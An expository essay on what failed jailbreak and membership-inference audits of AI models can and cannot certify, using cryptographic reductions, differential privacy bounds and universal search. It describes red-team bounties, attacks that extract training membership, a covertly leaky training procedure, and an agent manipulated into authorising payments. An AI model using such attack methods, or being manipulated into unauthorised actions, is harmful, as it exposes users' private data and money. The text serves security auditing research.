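# Does a failed attack certify security against stronger adversaries? Computational security arguments in red-team and privacy audits of AI models

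## What a failed attack shows, and what a certificate would have to show

In a security or privacy audit of an AI model, the auditor attacks the trained model and any safeguards around it to find out whether it leaks private data or produces behaviour its developer has forbidden. If an attack succeeds, the auditor has the leaked data or forbidden output as proof. Many audits end in a null result, meaning that no attack succeeded. Somebody then has to decide how much protection that result implies against attackers who are better equipped than the auditor.

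Privacy audits mostly use membership inference, an attack that tries to decide whether a given record was in a model's training data. *SoK* (Salem, Cherubin and colleagues, 2022) explains the risk with the example of a hospital that trains a model on the clinical records of patients with an infectious disease. Anyone who can establish that a neighbour's record was in the training set learns that the neighbour was infected.

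The other common audit is the red-team campaign, in which people or automated systems act as attackers and try to elicit forbidden behaviour. With chatbots, they usually look for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get round the model's safety restrictions. In June 2026 SC Media reported that a public bug bounty for Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 drew about 100,000 attempts and an estimated 1,000 hours of effort. It produced two jailbreaks that worked for a single task, but no universal jailbreak (one that works across many forbidden requests). The research organisation FAR.AI instead measures how much it costs to break a model. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it reported testing four leading models under identical conditions. It did not break Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but it broke Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 for less than $300 each.

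"Held" means held against the attacks FAR.AI's testers tried. Anthropic's null result for a later model, Fable 5.1, is limited in the same way. Its statement, "We have not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak", reports only what a search found. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns against inferring more from such statements, since red teams often miss flaws, particularly when they have limited access or resources. Results also depend on who is on the team, their instructions, the number of attack rounds and whether the model has access to tools.

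### The guessing game

Researchers borrowed the distinguishing game from cryptography to state precisely what an attack achieved. An adversary, or attacker, is any procedure that tries to break a stated security or privacy property. A distinguisher is an adversary that receives something produced in one of two situations and must determine which one.

*Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) defines membership inference as a guessing game. A referee draws a training set at random from a population, trains the model on it, and flips a fair coin. She then picks a record from the training set if the coin lands heads, or draws a fresh one from the population if it lands tails. The adversary gets the record, access to the model, the size of the training set and the population's probability distribution, and must guess how the coin landed. Only the model can help,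 because the record alone is equally likely under heads and tails.

The score is the adversary's advantage, its improvement over blind guessing:

$$\text{Adv} = 2\Pr[\text{correct guess}] - 1$$

Advantage is 0 for a coin-flipper and 1 for a perfect attack. It equals the rate at which the adversary correctly labels members as members, minus the rate at which it wrongly labels non-members as members. When blind guessing succeeds with some other probability $G$, Salem and colleagues give the general form $(\Pr[\text{correct}] - G)/(1 - G)$. A red team would almost never obtain a forbidden output by blind guessing, so $G$ is close to 0 and the advantage is approximately the success rate.

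Suppose an auditor plays the membership game on 10,000 records, half of them members, and the attack gets 5,040 right, an accuracy of 0.504. The 95% interval for the accuracy is about 0.494 to 0.514, which includes chance, so this is a null result. The top of the interval corresponds to an advantage of about 0.028. The auditor can therefore state, with the usual statistical confidence, that this attack has at most that advantage on records drawn in this way.

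That is a real finding, but it bounds only one attack, and it doesn't rule out serious harm even from that one. If the model has memorised 80 of the records, and the attack recognises those 80 with certainty and guesses at random on the remaining 9,920, it will get an average of 80 + 4,960 = 5,040 right. The accuracy figure is the same, although 80 people have lost their privacy completely. Salem and colleagues point out more generally that an attack with roughly 50% accuracy across a population can do much better on particular individuals, which is why some researchers prefer to count an attack as successful if it is reliable on even a few cases.

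### One adversary or every adversary

A certificate is a justified statement that every adversary in a stated class has at most a stated chance of success. Set it beside the null result and the difference is in the quantifier. The auditor has shown

$$\text{Adv}(A_0) \le 0.028 \quad \text{for the attack } A_0 \text{ that she ran,}$$

whereas a certificate has the form

$$\text{Adv}(A) \le \alpha \quad \text{for every } A \text{ in the class } \mathcal{C}.$$

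Running fifty more attacks yields fifty more statements of the first form. The class $\mathcal{C}$ is normally infinite, so no finite number of these statements establishes one of the second form without an argument that connects the attacks in the class to the attacks that were run.

Certificates do exist. The best-known kind for training data comes from differential privacy, which is a property of a training algorithm and not of any single model it produces. The algorithm has to use randomness, so that the same data can lead to different models. Take any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one person's record, and any set $T$ of possible outputs. The algorithm $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for all such choices,

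$$\Pr[M(D) \in T] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in T] + \delta.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0$, replacing one person's record can make any outcome at most about 10.5% more likely. *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (Sarwate, Calmon and colleagues, 2025) explains the inequality as a limit on how well anyone can tell from the output which of the two datasets was used.

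It takes only a few lines to turn that into a bound on advantage. Write $P_{FA}$ for the adversary's rate of false alarms and $P_{MD}$ for its rate of missed detections. Differential privacy forces both of these to hold:

$$P_{FA} + e^{\varepsilon} P_{MD} \ge 1 - \delta, \qquad e^{\varepsilon} P_{FA} + P_{MD} \ge 1 - \delta.$$

Add them and divide by $1 + e^{\varepsilon}$, and the two error rates together must come to at least $2(1-\delta)/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$. The advantage is 1 minus both error rates, so

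$$\text{Adv} \le \frac{e^{\varepsilon} - 1 + 2\delta}{e^{\varepsilon} + 1}.$$

No step depends on how the adversary works. *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies* (2020) proves this bound for all attacks, including one by an adversary who knows every training record except the last and has two candidates for it. According to *Bayesian Estimation of Differential Privacy* (2022), the bound holds even if the adversary chooses the dataset and the two candidates. The earlier bound of Yeom and colleagues, $e^{\varepsilon} - 1$, also covers every membership adversary, but it is looser and becomes uninformative once $\varepsilon$ passes about 0.69, because no advantage can exceed 1.

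At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0$, the tighter bound is about 0.050, and it holds for all attacks, including ones nobody has invented yet. The auditor's figure of 0.028 applies to only one attack, though someone comparing the two numbers in a summary table might prefer it because it is lower.

A certificate can also be true but guarantee almost no protection. At $\varepsilon = 8$, the same formula allows an advantage of 0.9993, or about 99.97% accuracy. *Theoretical Guarantees for Model Auditing with Finite Adversaries* (Diaz, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) points out that developers often choose large values of $\varepsilon$ to keep their models useful, and gives this as one reason to attack even models that come with a privacy proof.

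No certificate covering "every adversary" can be true if the rules of the game fix the right answer in advance, because one of those adversaries is a program that simply prints that answer. Salem and colleagues note this problem and compare it to an old difficulty in defining the security of hash functions. The fix is to make the answer depend on something random, such as the referee's coin, so that no adversary can have it built in.

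### How the next attacker can be stronger

Without a certificate, the auditor has to worry about attackers who search better than she does, have more capacity, know more, or make more attempts or different ones.

An attacker can search better without extra resources. Many privacy attacks are themselves machine-learning models, which the auditor trains to tell members of the target model's training set from non-members, and this training can stall. Two auditors can start with the same network, data and access, and one can end up with a useless attack because she stopped too early or started from an unlucky setting. Her null result then comes from how she trained the attack.

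Capacity is the set of functions an adversary can compute, such as all the functions that networks of one fixed architecture can represent. If the leak shows up only in a complicated combination of the model's outputs, a small network may be unable to compute that combination however well the auditor trains it, while a larger network can.

Attackers differ in what they know. An attacker may only be able to query the model, may hold its internal weights, or may have something in between, such as the architecture and some of the training settings. She may also have data resembling the training data, or know a secret. Yeom and colleagues built an example of the last kind, a malicious training procedure whose models behave almost normally. An attacker colluding with the trainer can use a model's ordinary answers to determine exactly whether a record was in the training data. They implemented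 the procedure on image-recognition networks, where it reduced predictive accuracy very little. The procedure need not overfit, so an auditor who relies on overfitting as a warning sign can miss the leak.

A thousand attempts will usually miss a flaw that shows up once in a million tries. The kind of attempt matters as well as the number. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a simple construction in which the harmful behaviour occurs only on a region of inputs that the test prompts almost never touch and that real use touches nearly all the time. A clean result on the test prompts then puts no upper limit on the rate of harm in deployment, unless the auditor can defend some assumption linking the test prompts to the inputs in real use.

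These differences tend to occur together, as they did in work on language models. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) ran membership attacks on models of 160 million to 12 billion parameters and found that in most settings the attacks barely beat random guessing. They attributed this partly to the models, which are trained for only a few passes over an enormous dataset, and partly to the data, where the boundary between members and non-members is fuzzy. If these were the only reasons, a better attack would not help much.

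In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested whether such failures came from the attacks or from the models. They used a compute-intensive attack that most earlier studies had avoided at this scale. The attacker trains many "reference" models, some with a given record and some without, to see how the record changes a model's behaviour. Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000. They measured the attack's success by AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen member above a randomly chosen non-member, so 0.5 is guessing. The attack's AUC was between 0.547 and 0.699 against typically trained models with 10 million to about 1 billion parameters.

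The stronger attack did beat chance, though not by a wide margin. The two teams attacked different models trained on different data, so the second result doesn't directly overturn the first. It does undercut any inference from the failure of low-compute attacks on language models to the failure of attacks in general. Hayes and colleagues also found diminishing returns from adding reference models. On a model of 140 million parameters, going from 1 reference model to 8 raised the AUC by 13.3% in relative terms, while going from 128 to 256 raised it by 0.2%. That plateau is the limit of what more reference models can do for this attack, and a differently designed attack could level off at a different AUC.

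### The question and four answers

In 2019, Diaz and colleagues considered what they called a finite adversary, a machine-learning model with fixed capacity and limited side information, which is a fair description of what auditors use. Any leak such an adversary finds is real, but its failure certifies nothing by itself, because a stronger adversary might still succeed. Diaz and colleagues asked under what conditions the failure would guarantee "that no other adversary will succeed".

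An auditor can't measure the best possible attack, that of an adversary with unlimited computation who knows the true probability distribution. If that attack failed, all others would too, but she has only a sample from the distribution and can't implement every possible adversary. A certificate therefore needs either an inference from the attacks she can run to the ones she can't, or an argument that doesn't use her attacks.

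Cryptographers take the second course and accept only a proof that covers every efficient adversary. This is usually a reduction, which turns any successful attack into a solution of a problem that they assume to be hard. Diaz and colleagues use approximation theory to prove that if the best possible attack is a smooth enough function, the failure of a small neural network on enough data can bound how well any attacker can do. A more modest approach certifies only against a named class of attackers, such as all networks of one architecture with one kind of access. A statistician can also treat the null result as evidence. Kaur shows that the weight of this evidence depends on the number of independent attempts and on how often the same procedure would have elicited harm from an unsafe model and from an acceptable one.

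## The cryptographic answer: only a proof covering every efficient adversary certifies

Cryptographers insist on a proof because testers can only try attacks they have thought of, and real attackers often think of others. Damgård's *A “proof-reading” of some issues in cryptography* gives the example of an early version of PKCS#1, a standard for sending messages encrypted with the public-key cipher RSA. Its designers overlooked that error messages from the decryption program could reveal something about the decrypted text. The cryptographer Daniel Bleichenbacher used them to read encrypted messages without breaking RSA. An auditor who had tested the standard by trying to invert RSA would have failed and reported a null result.

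A proof that any attack on the standard yields a way to invert RSA would have ruled out Bleichenbacher's attack in advance. Bellare (1999), in *Practice-Oriented Provable-Security*, describes something close to that. RSA Corporation replaced the broken format with one called OAEP, which Bellare had helped to design and which came with such a proof. Bleichenbacher's attack does not work on OAEP, although its designers hadn't thought of that attack. (Proofs can go wrong too: Victor Shoup later found a gap in the original argument, and other cryptographers closed it for RSA.)

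Damgård also describes a case with neither a known attack nor a proof. An adversary records all the encrypted traffic on a network, then breaks into some of the computers one at a time, choosing each target based on what she has read so far. Nobody had proved for ordinary encryption that she learns only the messages sent to those computers, though this seems obvious because every computer has its own independent key. The usual definition of security concerns a single key that stays secret, and the natural attempt at a proof fails. When Damgård wrote, cryptographers knew a less efficient kind of encryption that was provably safe here, but they did not know whether the ordinary kind was safe. He thought it would be "very naive" to conclude that no attack existed because nobody could think of one.

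### What counts as an efficient adversary

The standard example is a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random string, called the seed, into a much longer string that should look random. Suppose the seed has 128 bits and the output has $2^{20}$, about a million. An adversary, called a distinguisher, receives either an output of the generator or a truly random string of the same length, and has to tell which. With unlimited time she almost always succeeds, because she can run the generator on all $2^{128}$ seeds and check whether her string turns up, which a truly random string almost never does. The bound from differential privacy covers every adversary, but a certificate for a generator can cover only every adversary who lacks the computing power for a search of that size.

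To make this exact, cryptographers use a security parameter $\lambda$, a number that the designer can raise to get more security, such as the length of the seed. An adversary is efficient if her running time is at most polynomial in $\lambda$, meaning at most $\lambda^c$ for some fixed $c$ once $\lambda$ is large. A quantity is negligible if it eventually falls below $1/\lambda^c$ for every $c$. So $2^{-\lambda}$ is negligible and $1/\lambda^{10}$ isn't. Two families of distributions $X_\lambda$ and $Y_\lambda$ are computationally indistinguishable, in the definition that Kalai (2025), in *Lecture 3*, gives, if for every efficient adversary $A$ there is a negligible function $\mu$ such that

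$$\big|\Pr[A(X_\lambda) = 1] - \Pr[A(Y_\lambda) = 1]\big| \le \mu(\lambda).$$

The left-hand side is the adversary's advantage, as in the membership game. A generator is secure, or pseudorandom, if its output is computationally indistinguishable from truly random bits. A cryptography text from Oregon State University calls this a "master" definition because it covers every statistical test, where a test is an efficient program that takes a string and answers yes or no.

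A negligible function multiplied by a polynomial is still negligible. Repeating an attack $\lambda^3$ times multiplies an adversary's chance of success by at most $\lambda^3$, so a negligible chance stays negligible.

However, the definition concerns only what happens as $\lambda$ grows, and a system in use has one fixed size. Leonid Levin constructed a function that is one-way (easy to compute and hard to invert) provided that any one-way function exists. Trevisan (2010), in *The Program-Enumeration Bottleneck in Average-Case Complexity Theory*, calculated that if the simplest one-way function takes 200 bits of code to describe, the guarantee for Levin's function starts at inputs of around $2^{450}$ bits, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

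Concrete security avoids this by dropping the limit. The claim becomes that every adversary running for at most $t$ steps has advantage at most $\epsilon$, with actual numbers for both. (This $\epsilon$ is a bound on advantage and has nothing to do with the $\varepsilon$ of differential privacy.)

Bellare's example is the CBC MAC, a way of computing a short tag with a secret key so that the recipient of a message can detect forgeries. It uses a block cipher, which scrambles data in blocks of $l$ bits. An adversary who has seen valid tags on $q$ messages of up to $n$ blocks each can forge a tag on a new one with probability at most

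$$\epsilon + \frac{3q^2n^2 + 1}{2^l},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the advantage that an adversary with slightly more time could have in telling the cipher from a random function. Take a million messages of about a thousand blocks each ($q = 2^{20}$, $n = 2^{10}$). With 64-bit blocks, as in the old cipher DES, the second term is about 0.19, which is no comfort to anybody. With 128-bit blocks it is about $10^{-20}$.

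Known attacks on the CBC MAC succeed after about $2^{l/2}$ messages, and the proof rules out success with many fewer if the messages are short. Bellare therefore treats attacks and proofs as complementary, because an attack gives a lower bound on a scheme's insecurity, a proof gives an upper bound, and matching bounds determine how insecure the scheme is.

### Attacks that exist although nobody can write them down

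Cryptographers usually strengthen the adversary further by giving her advice, a string that may differ for each value of $\lambda$ and that nobody needs to know how to compute. An adversary with such advice is called non-uniform. The advice must be at most polynomial in length in $\lambda$, because otherwise it could list the generator's outputs on all $2^\lambda$ seeds, and no generator would be secure. *On Differential Privacy and Adaptive Data Analysis with Bounded Space* (Dinur, Stemmer and colleagues, 2023) describes security against non-uniform adversaries as a standard assumption for encryption schemes.

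The definition is supposed to cover every attack that exists, including those that nobody can yet write down. *Formalizing Human Ignorance* (Rogaway, 2007) uses hash functions to show that such attacks can exist. A hash function $H$ turns a string of any length into one of fixed length $n$. A collision is a pair of different strings with the same hash, and cryptographers call $H$ collision-resistant if collisions are hard to find. There are $2^{n+1} - 1$ strings of length at most $n$, counting the empty one, and only $2^n$ possible hashes, so two of those strings must collide. Hence there is a short, fast program that prints them. For SHA-512, a widely used hash function with 512-bit outputs, the program would contain two strings of at most 64 bytes each and find a collision with probability 1, but nobody has published it.

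If "secure" means that no efficient adversary exists, then no fixed hash function is secure. Theorists have usually responded by defining security for a large family of hash functions, where a public key, chosen at random after the adversary is fixed, selects the function to attack. The adversary's advice can't contain a collision for every key because there are too many keys.

Rogaway objects that this isn't how people use hash functions, since a standards body publishes one function and doesn't change it. He would rather have the cryptographer give an explicit recipe for turning any attack on the system into a collision-finder, instead of proving that a collision-finder exists if an attack does, which is trivially true. Then anyone who knows how to break the system also knows how to find collisions, so the remaining assumption is that nobody knows how to find them.

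The same difficulty affects a fixed chatbot. If it has a universal jailbreak, there is a short program that prints it, and this program is an efficient adversary with a success rate close to 1. So the claim that no efficient adversary can jailbreak the model is true only if no universal jailbreak exists. A red team's null result supports the kind of claim Rogaway makes, that the team did not know a jailbreak after a given amount of work.

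### One reduction in full

Bellare describes a reduction as a wrapper: take the program that breaks the system, put some simple code around it, and the result is a program that breaks the thing underneath. Andrew Yao's theorem on pseudorandom generators, from 1982, is a good one to follow through, because it starts from a single kind of test and reaches a conclusion about all efficient tests. (Yao did not include a proof, and according to Reyzin, in *Notes for BU CAS CS 538*, he never published one.)

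The single kind of test is next-bit prediction. A predictor chooses a position in the generator's output, sees all the bits before it, and guesses the next one. A generator is next-bit unpredictable if no efficient predictor is right with probability noticeably above 1/2. By Yao's theorem, this property is equivalent to pseudorandomness, although it seems much weaker because a distinguisher can look at the whole string at once and search for any pattern.

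The easy direction is that a good predictor can be used to distinguish the generator's output from truly random bits, by checking whether its guess about the string is right. The guess is right half the time on truly random bits and more often on the generator's output.

For the other direction, suppose a distinguisher $A$ outputs 1 more often on the generator's output than on random bits, and call the difference $\epsilon$. The proof that Boneh and Shoup (2016), in *A Graduate Course in Applied Cryptography*, give uses a hybrid argument, which gets from one distribution to the other through a series of small changes. If the output has $L$ bits, hybrid $j$ consists of the generator's first $L - j$ bits followed by $j$ truly random ones. Let $p_j$ be the probability that $A$ outputs 1 on hybrid $j$. Here is a made-up example with $L = 4$:

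| Hybrid | Bits from the generator | Truly random bits | Probability that $A$ outputs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 4 | none | 0.70 |
| 1 | 1 to 3 | 4 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 1 and 2 | 3 and 4 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 to 4 | 0.52 |
| 4 | none | 1 to 4 | 0.50 |

$A$'s advantage is 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20. The four drops from row to row must add up to the same figure:

$$\epsilon = p_0 - p_L = \sum_{j=1}^{L} (p_{j-1} - p_j).$$

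So the average drop is $\epsilon/L$, which is 0.05 here. Each drop comes from replacing one of the generator's bits with a random bit. The largest drop, 0.13, comes from replacing bit 3, so $A$ must be sensitive to whether bit 3 is the one the generator outputs after bits 1 and 2.

The predictor uses that sensitivity to guess bit 3. It takes the two bits it has seen, appends two random bits, and gives all four to $A$. If $A$ outputs 1, the predictor guesses that bit 3 equals the random bit it put in that position. Otherwise it guesses the opposite bit.

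Its success rate follows from a short calculation. The random bit is correct half the time, and then the string is a sample of hybrid 1, on which $A$ outputs 1 with probability 0.68. On hybrid 2 the probability is 0.55, and since hybrid 2 has the correct bit in that position half the time, $A$ must output 1 with probability 0.42 when the bit is wrong. The predictor is right if the random bit is correct and $A$ outputs 1, or if it is wrong and $A$ outputs 0:

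$$\tfrac12(0.68) + \tfrac12(1 - 0.42) = 0.63.$$

That is 1/2 plus the drop of 0.13. The same calculation works for every position, so the predictor for step $j$ succeeds with probability $\tfrac12 + (p_{j-1} - p_j)$.

Somebody still has to choose the position. Kalai's version of the proof uses the fact that at least one drop must be as large as the average. The right position may differ for each $\lambda$, so the predictor needs it as advice. Boneh and Shoup have the predictor pick a position at random, which gives a single program with no advice and a success probability of exactly

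$$\frac12 + \frac{\epsilon}{L}.$$

Measured as in the membership game, where advantage is twice the accuracy minus one, the predictor's advantage is $2\epsilon/L$. The predictor runs $A$ once and does almost nothing else, so it takes barely more time than $A$.

By the contrapositive, if no predictor with that much time is right with probability above $\tfrac12 + 2^{-60}$, and the output has $2^{20}$ bits, then no distinguisher has an advantage above $2^{20} \times 2^{-60} = 2^{-40}$, or about one in a trillion. The factor $L$ is the loss in the reduction. For an output of $2^{50}$ bits, the same assumption about predictors would give a bound of only $2^{-10}$, or about one in a thousand.

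### When one failed test is enough

The Stanford notes *Pseudo-Random Number Generators* sum up Yao's theorem in the words "The next bit test is universal." The test is the task of predicting the next bit, and the theorem requires every efficient program to fail at it. An auditor who trains one good next-bit predictor and watches it fail therefore cannot conclude that the generator is secure.

A toy generator shows how wrong the auditor could be. It takes a 128-bit seed and outputs the seed followed by one more bit, which is 1 if the seed contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. The first 128 bits are truly random, so nobody can predict them. Suppose the auditor's predictor uses the previous 100 bits for each guess. It will also be right exactly half the time on the last bit, because the 28 bits it doesn't use are equally likely to contain an odd or even number of ones. More data or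 longer training won't help. But a one-line program that counts all the ones in the seed predicts the last bit correctly every time.

Boneh and Shoup give a real example, the random-number function in Java 8. Each step of the generator outputs 26 bits of a 48-bit internal state. The other 22 bits can take about four million values, so an attacker can try them all in less than a second, check each against the next few outputs, and then predict every later output. Generators of this type may be good enough for simulations, where nobody is trying to predict the outputs.

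By Yao's reduction, if the auditor builds a predictor around a distinguisher $A$ as above and finds that the predictor is right with probability at most $\tfrac12 + \delta$, then $A$ has advantage at most $L\delta$. This bound applies only to $A$, because a different distinguisher gives a different predictor, which she hasn't run. To conclude from one failed test that every efficient test fails, she would need a proof that if any efficient test succeeded, the one she ran would succeed too.

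### Levin's universal search

A program with nearly this property exists. In the 1970s Levin stated that every search problem has an algorithm that is optimal up to a constant factor and an added polynomial term. A search problem here is one where a program can quickly check a proposed solution. *Levin's Great Discoveries* (2011) notes that he gave no indication of how to build such an algorithm.

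The search runs every possible program in parallel, giving a program of length $\ell$ bits a share $2^{-\ell}$ of the running time. It checks each output and stops at the first solution. If some program of length $\ell$ finds a solution in $t$ steps, the search finds one within about $2^{\ell+1} t$ steps, plus the time for checking.

Suppose a red team can check automatically whether a prompt has produced a forbidden output. It could then run Levin's search against a model. If the search failed after $T$ steps, the team could state that no program of length $\ell$ finds a working prompt in fewer than about $T/2^{\ell+1}$ steps. This single failed search would certify security against every short, fast attack, including those nobody has imagined.

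The factor $2^{\ell+1}$ makes the search slow. Trevisan remarks that it may be extremely slow even when the competing program is only about 10 bytes long. A machine performing $10^{18}$ steps a second performs about $3 \times 10^{25}$ in a year. Ten bytes is 80 bits, so the factor is $2^{81}$, or about $2.4 \times 10^{24}$. After a year, the red team could rule out only those 10-byte programs that finish within about 13 steps. Any realistic attack script is hundreds or thousands of bytes long, and every extra byte multiplies the search time by 256.

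Better engineering is unlikely to fix this. Hutter, in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm*, constructed a variant that is only 5 times slower than the fastest provably correct program, but it has a long start-up time. Trevisan points out that this start-up time grows exponentially with the length of the program and of the proof. He also shows that if the slowdown of a universal search grew only polynomially with program length, then P would equal NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are easy to check would also be easy to solve. As with the hash collision, every solvable puzzle has a short, fast program that contains the answer, so a universal search that was never much slower than any short program would solve every such puzzle quickly.

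### Where the failed attacks went

Cryptographers cannot yet prove that a pseudorandom generator is secure without unproven assumptions. The University of Otago's *PRGs and security* (2023) explains that anyone given the seed can easily check whether a string is an output of the generator. If P equalled NP, an efficient program could make that check without the seed, and no generator would be secure. So a proof that a secure generator exists would also prove that P differs from NP, which remains an open question.

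Every reduction of this kind therefore rests on an assumption. In a typical example from Kalai's lectures, breaking a simple encryption scheme would mean distinguishing a generator's output from random bits, and cryptographers can build such a generator from any one-way function. Nobody has proved that a one-way function exists. Damgård stresses that a security proof only relates a system's security to an unproved claim that some computational problem is hard.

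Cryptographers believe the problem is hard because many capable people have tried to solve it and failed. They therefore rely on null results too, and concluding that nobody can do something because nobody has done it is no more valid for factoring large numbers than for jailbreaking a chatbot. Some widely trusted assumptions have later turned out to be false.

Still, cryptographers have much better null results to rely on. Bellare notes that with a reduction, people don't need to attack each new system directly and can concentrate on the few basic problems underneath. Every failed attempt to invert RSA is evidence for the security of all the systems that reduce to it, and the evidence accumulates over decades. The public bounty for Claude Fable 5 took an estimated 1,000 hours of work but gave evidence about only that model, so testers had to start again when Anthropic released Fable 5.1.

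Damgård also wants the problem to be simple, natural and well studied, since otherwise the theorem may amount to little more than "the system is secure under the assumption that it is secure". A proof that assumed a particular chatbot is hard to jailbreak would have this flaw.

The strength of the guarantee also depends on how efficient the reduction is. Suppose solving the underlying problem takes at least $2^{80}$ steps, and the reduction turns an attack taking $T$ steps into a solution taking $T^2$. Then the proof shows only that an attack needs at least $2^{40}$ steps, which a modern computer can manage. Damgård thinks such a loose reduction is still worth having. It doesn't help in choosing key sizes, but it shows that the design has no shortcut like Bleichenbacher's around the hard problem.

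### Models without reductions, and parts that have them

The obvious objection is that nobody has a reduction for a trained model. A reduction needs a definition of security, which Bellare considers probably the central step in the whole method, and there is no mathematical definition of a harmful answer. It also needs a hard problem. Designers build a cipher or protocol so that breaking it would mean solving a problem they chose, but training adjusts billions of weights until the model does well on its data, so there is no reason why a successful jailbreak should help anyone solve a hard problem such as factoring. On the strict cryptographic view, then, no audit of a model's behaviour has ever produced a certificate, and none is likely to soon.

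A cryptographer can reply that some other parts of a deployed system can have proofs. One example is the noise that a differentially private training algorithm adds. The privacy proof assumes truly random noise, and at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0$ it limits every membership adversary to an advantage of about 0.050. In practice, the noise may well come from a pseudorandom generator. If no efficient distinguisher has an advantage above $\gamma$ against that generator, then every efficient membership adversary has an advantage of at most $0.050 + 2\gamma$.

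Suppose an efficient membership attack is right more than 52.5% + $\gamma$ of the time when the training noise comes from the generator. The attack can be used to build a distinguisher that receives a string, flips a coin to choose between the two datasets, trains the model using the string as its source of noise, and checks whether the attack guesses the dataset correctly. With truly random bits, the attack is right at most 52.5% of the time, so the distinguisher separates the generator's bits from random ones by more than $\gamma$, which contradicts the assumption about the generator. The result is a computational form of differential privacy, which holds only against efficient adversaries.

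Suppose a model with a billion parameters is trained for 100,000 steps, using 32 random bits per parameter at each step, or $3.2 \times 10^{15}$ bits in total. If we know only that predictors succeed with probability at most $\tfrac12 + 2^{-60}$, Yao's theorem gives $\gamma \approx 0.0028$, and the bound on the attack rises from 0.050 to about 0.056. The distinguisher also has to train the model, so the generator must be secure against adversaries with enough compute for a training run. If that takes $10^{25}$ operations, or about $2^{83}$, an 80-bit seed is too short, because an adversary with that much compute could come close to trying every seed. The ChaCha20 generator that Boneh and Shoup describe has a 256-bit seed.

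Access control can have a proof too. For example, a bank server might carry out a payment proposed by an AI agent only if the account holder has signed it digitally. Signature schemes usually hash the message first and sign the hash, which is one of Rogaway's examples. An attacker who forges a signature on a new message has either found a collision, because the message has the same hash as one the account holder already signed, or forged a signature on a new hash, which breaks the underlying signature scheme. Her chance of success is at most the sum of her chances of finding a collision and of breaking the underlying scheme.

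This proof needs no information about the agent because it covers every efficient program without the key, including an agent that an attacker has taken over completely. A red team could spend years failing to manipulate the agent and still establish less about forged payments.

The proof covers only forgery, though, and a system can misuse a sound component. Bellare's example is an encryption mode called ECB, which leaks information about the message even when the cipher it uses is sound. In the payment system, the account holder may sign something that the agent has described misleadingly, or the developer may give the agent the key to avoid asking for a signature every time. In either case, an attacker who can manipulate the agent gets a payment with a valid signature without forging anything.

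## The approximation answer: a small network's failure can bound every attacker

If one next-bit predictor fails, an auditor can't rule out that another would succeed, because she has no proof that hers would succeed whenever another could. Diaz and colleagues found such a proof for a simpler game, in which the attacker guesses a secret from a fixed output of the model. If the best guess is a smooth function of the output, a small neural network can approximate it, so when the auditor's network fails, the best attack can't do much better. The proof doesn't assume that any problem is hard, and it covers attackers with unlimited computing power.

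### The audit as a prediction problem

The secret $S$ is $+1$ or $-1$, assumed equally likely. In a membership audit, $+1$ means that a record was in the training data. The attacker sees $T$, which can be a single number, such as the model's confidence score on that record, or a list of numbers. The same set-up also covers leaks where $S$ is a protected attribute such as gender and $T$ is a prediction that shouldn't reveal it.

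An attack is a function $h$ that turns $T$ into a number, ideally close to $S$. Its loss is the average of $(h(T) - S)^2$. A perfect attack has loss 0, and one that ignores $T$ and always answers 0 has loss 1. The lowest loss that any attack can reach is called the minimum mean-square error, written $L^*$. The auditor hopes to show that $L^*$ is close to 1.

She has $n$ independent examples of $T$ for which she knows the secret. She also has a two-layer network with $k$ neurons, which computes functions of the form

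$$h(t) = c_0 + c_1\,\sigma(a_1 \cdot t + b_1) + \dots + c_k\,\sigma(a_k \cdot t + b_k), \qquad \sigma(z) = \tanh(z/2).$$

Each neuron contributes one S-shaped curve. The auditor adjusts the weights until the average loss on her examples is as low as this network can make it. Call that minimum $\hat L$. Theorem 1 of Diaz and colleagues says that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$ over the draw of the examples,

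$$\hat L - L^* \;\le\; (2 + DC)^2 \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}} \;+\; \frac{(DC)^2}{k} \;+\; \frac{4DC}{\sqrt{k}}.$$

Here $D$ is the largest distance between two possible values of $T$, and $C$ is the Barron constant, which measures how fast the best attack varies. If $\hat L$ is high and the right-hand side is small, $L^*$ must be high too.

### Why one network is enough

With squared loss, the best answer to an output $t$ is the average of $S$ over all cases with that output, $\eta(t) = E[S \mid T = t]$. If 70% of the records that score 0.9 are members, then $\eta(0.9) = 0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$. No amount of computing power can improve on this function, so $L^*$ is the loss of $\eta$.

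The auditor doesn't know $\eta$, but some network in her class resembles it. Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, proved that networks with one layer of S-shaped neurons can approximate a suitable function with a squared error that shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of neurons. In the form used here, there is a network $\eta_k$ with $k$ neurons whose root-mean-square distance from $\eta$ is at most $DC/\sqrt{k}$. The auditor doesn't have to find $\eta_k$, because the argument only requires that it exists.

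She must still allow for luck in the sample. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of $n$ independent, bounded quantities can stray from its expected value. The squared error of $\eta_k$ on one example is at most $(2 + DC)^2$, which gives the term with $n$ in it. Putting the steps together, and writing $\hat L(\eta_k)$ for the loss of $\eta_k$ on the sample and $L(\eta_k)$ for its true loss:

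$$\hat L \;\le\; \hat L(\eta_k) \;\le\; L(\eta_k) + \text{sampling error} \;\le\; L^* + \text{approximation error} + \text{sampling error}.$$

The first inequality holds because the auditor minimised over every network of this size, and $\eta_k$ is one of them.

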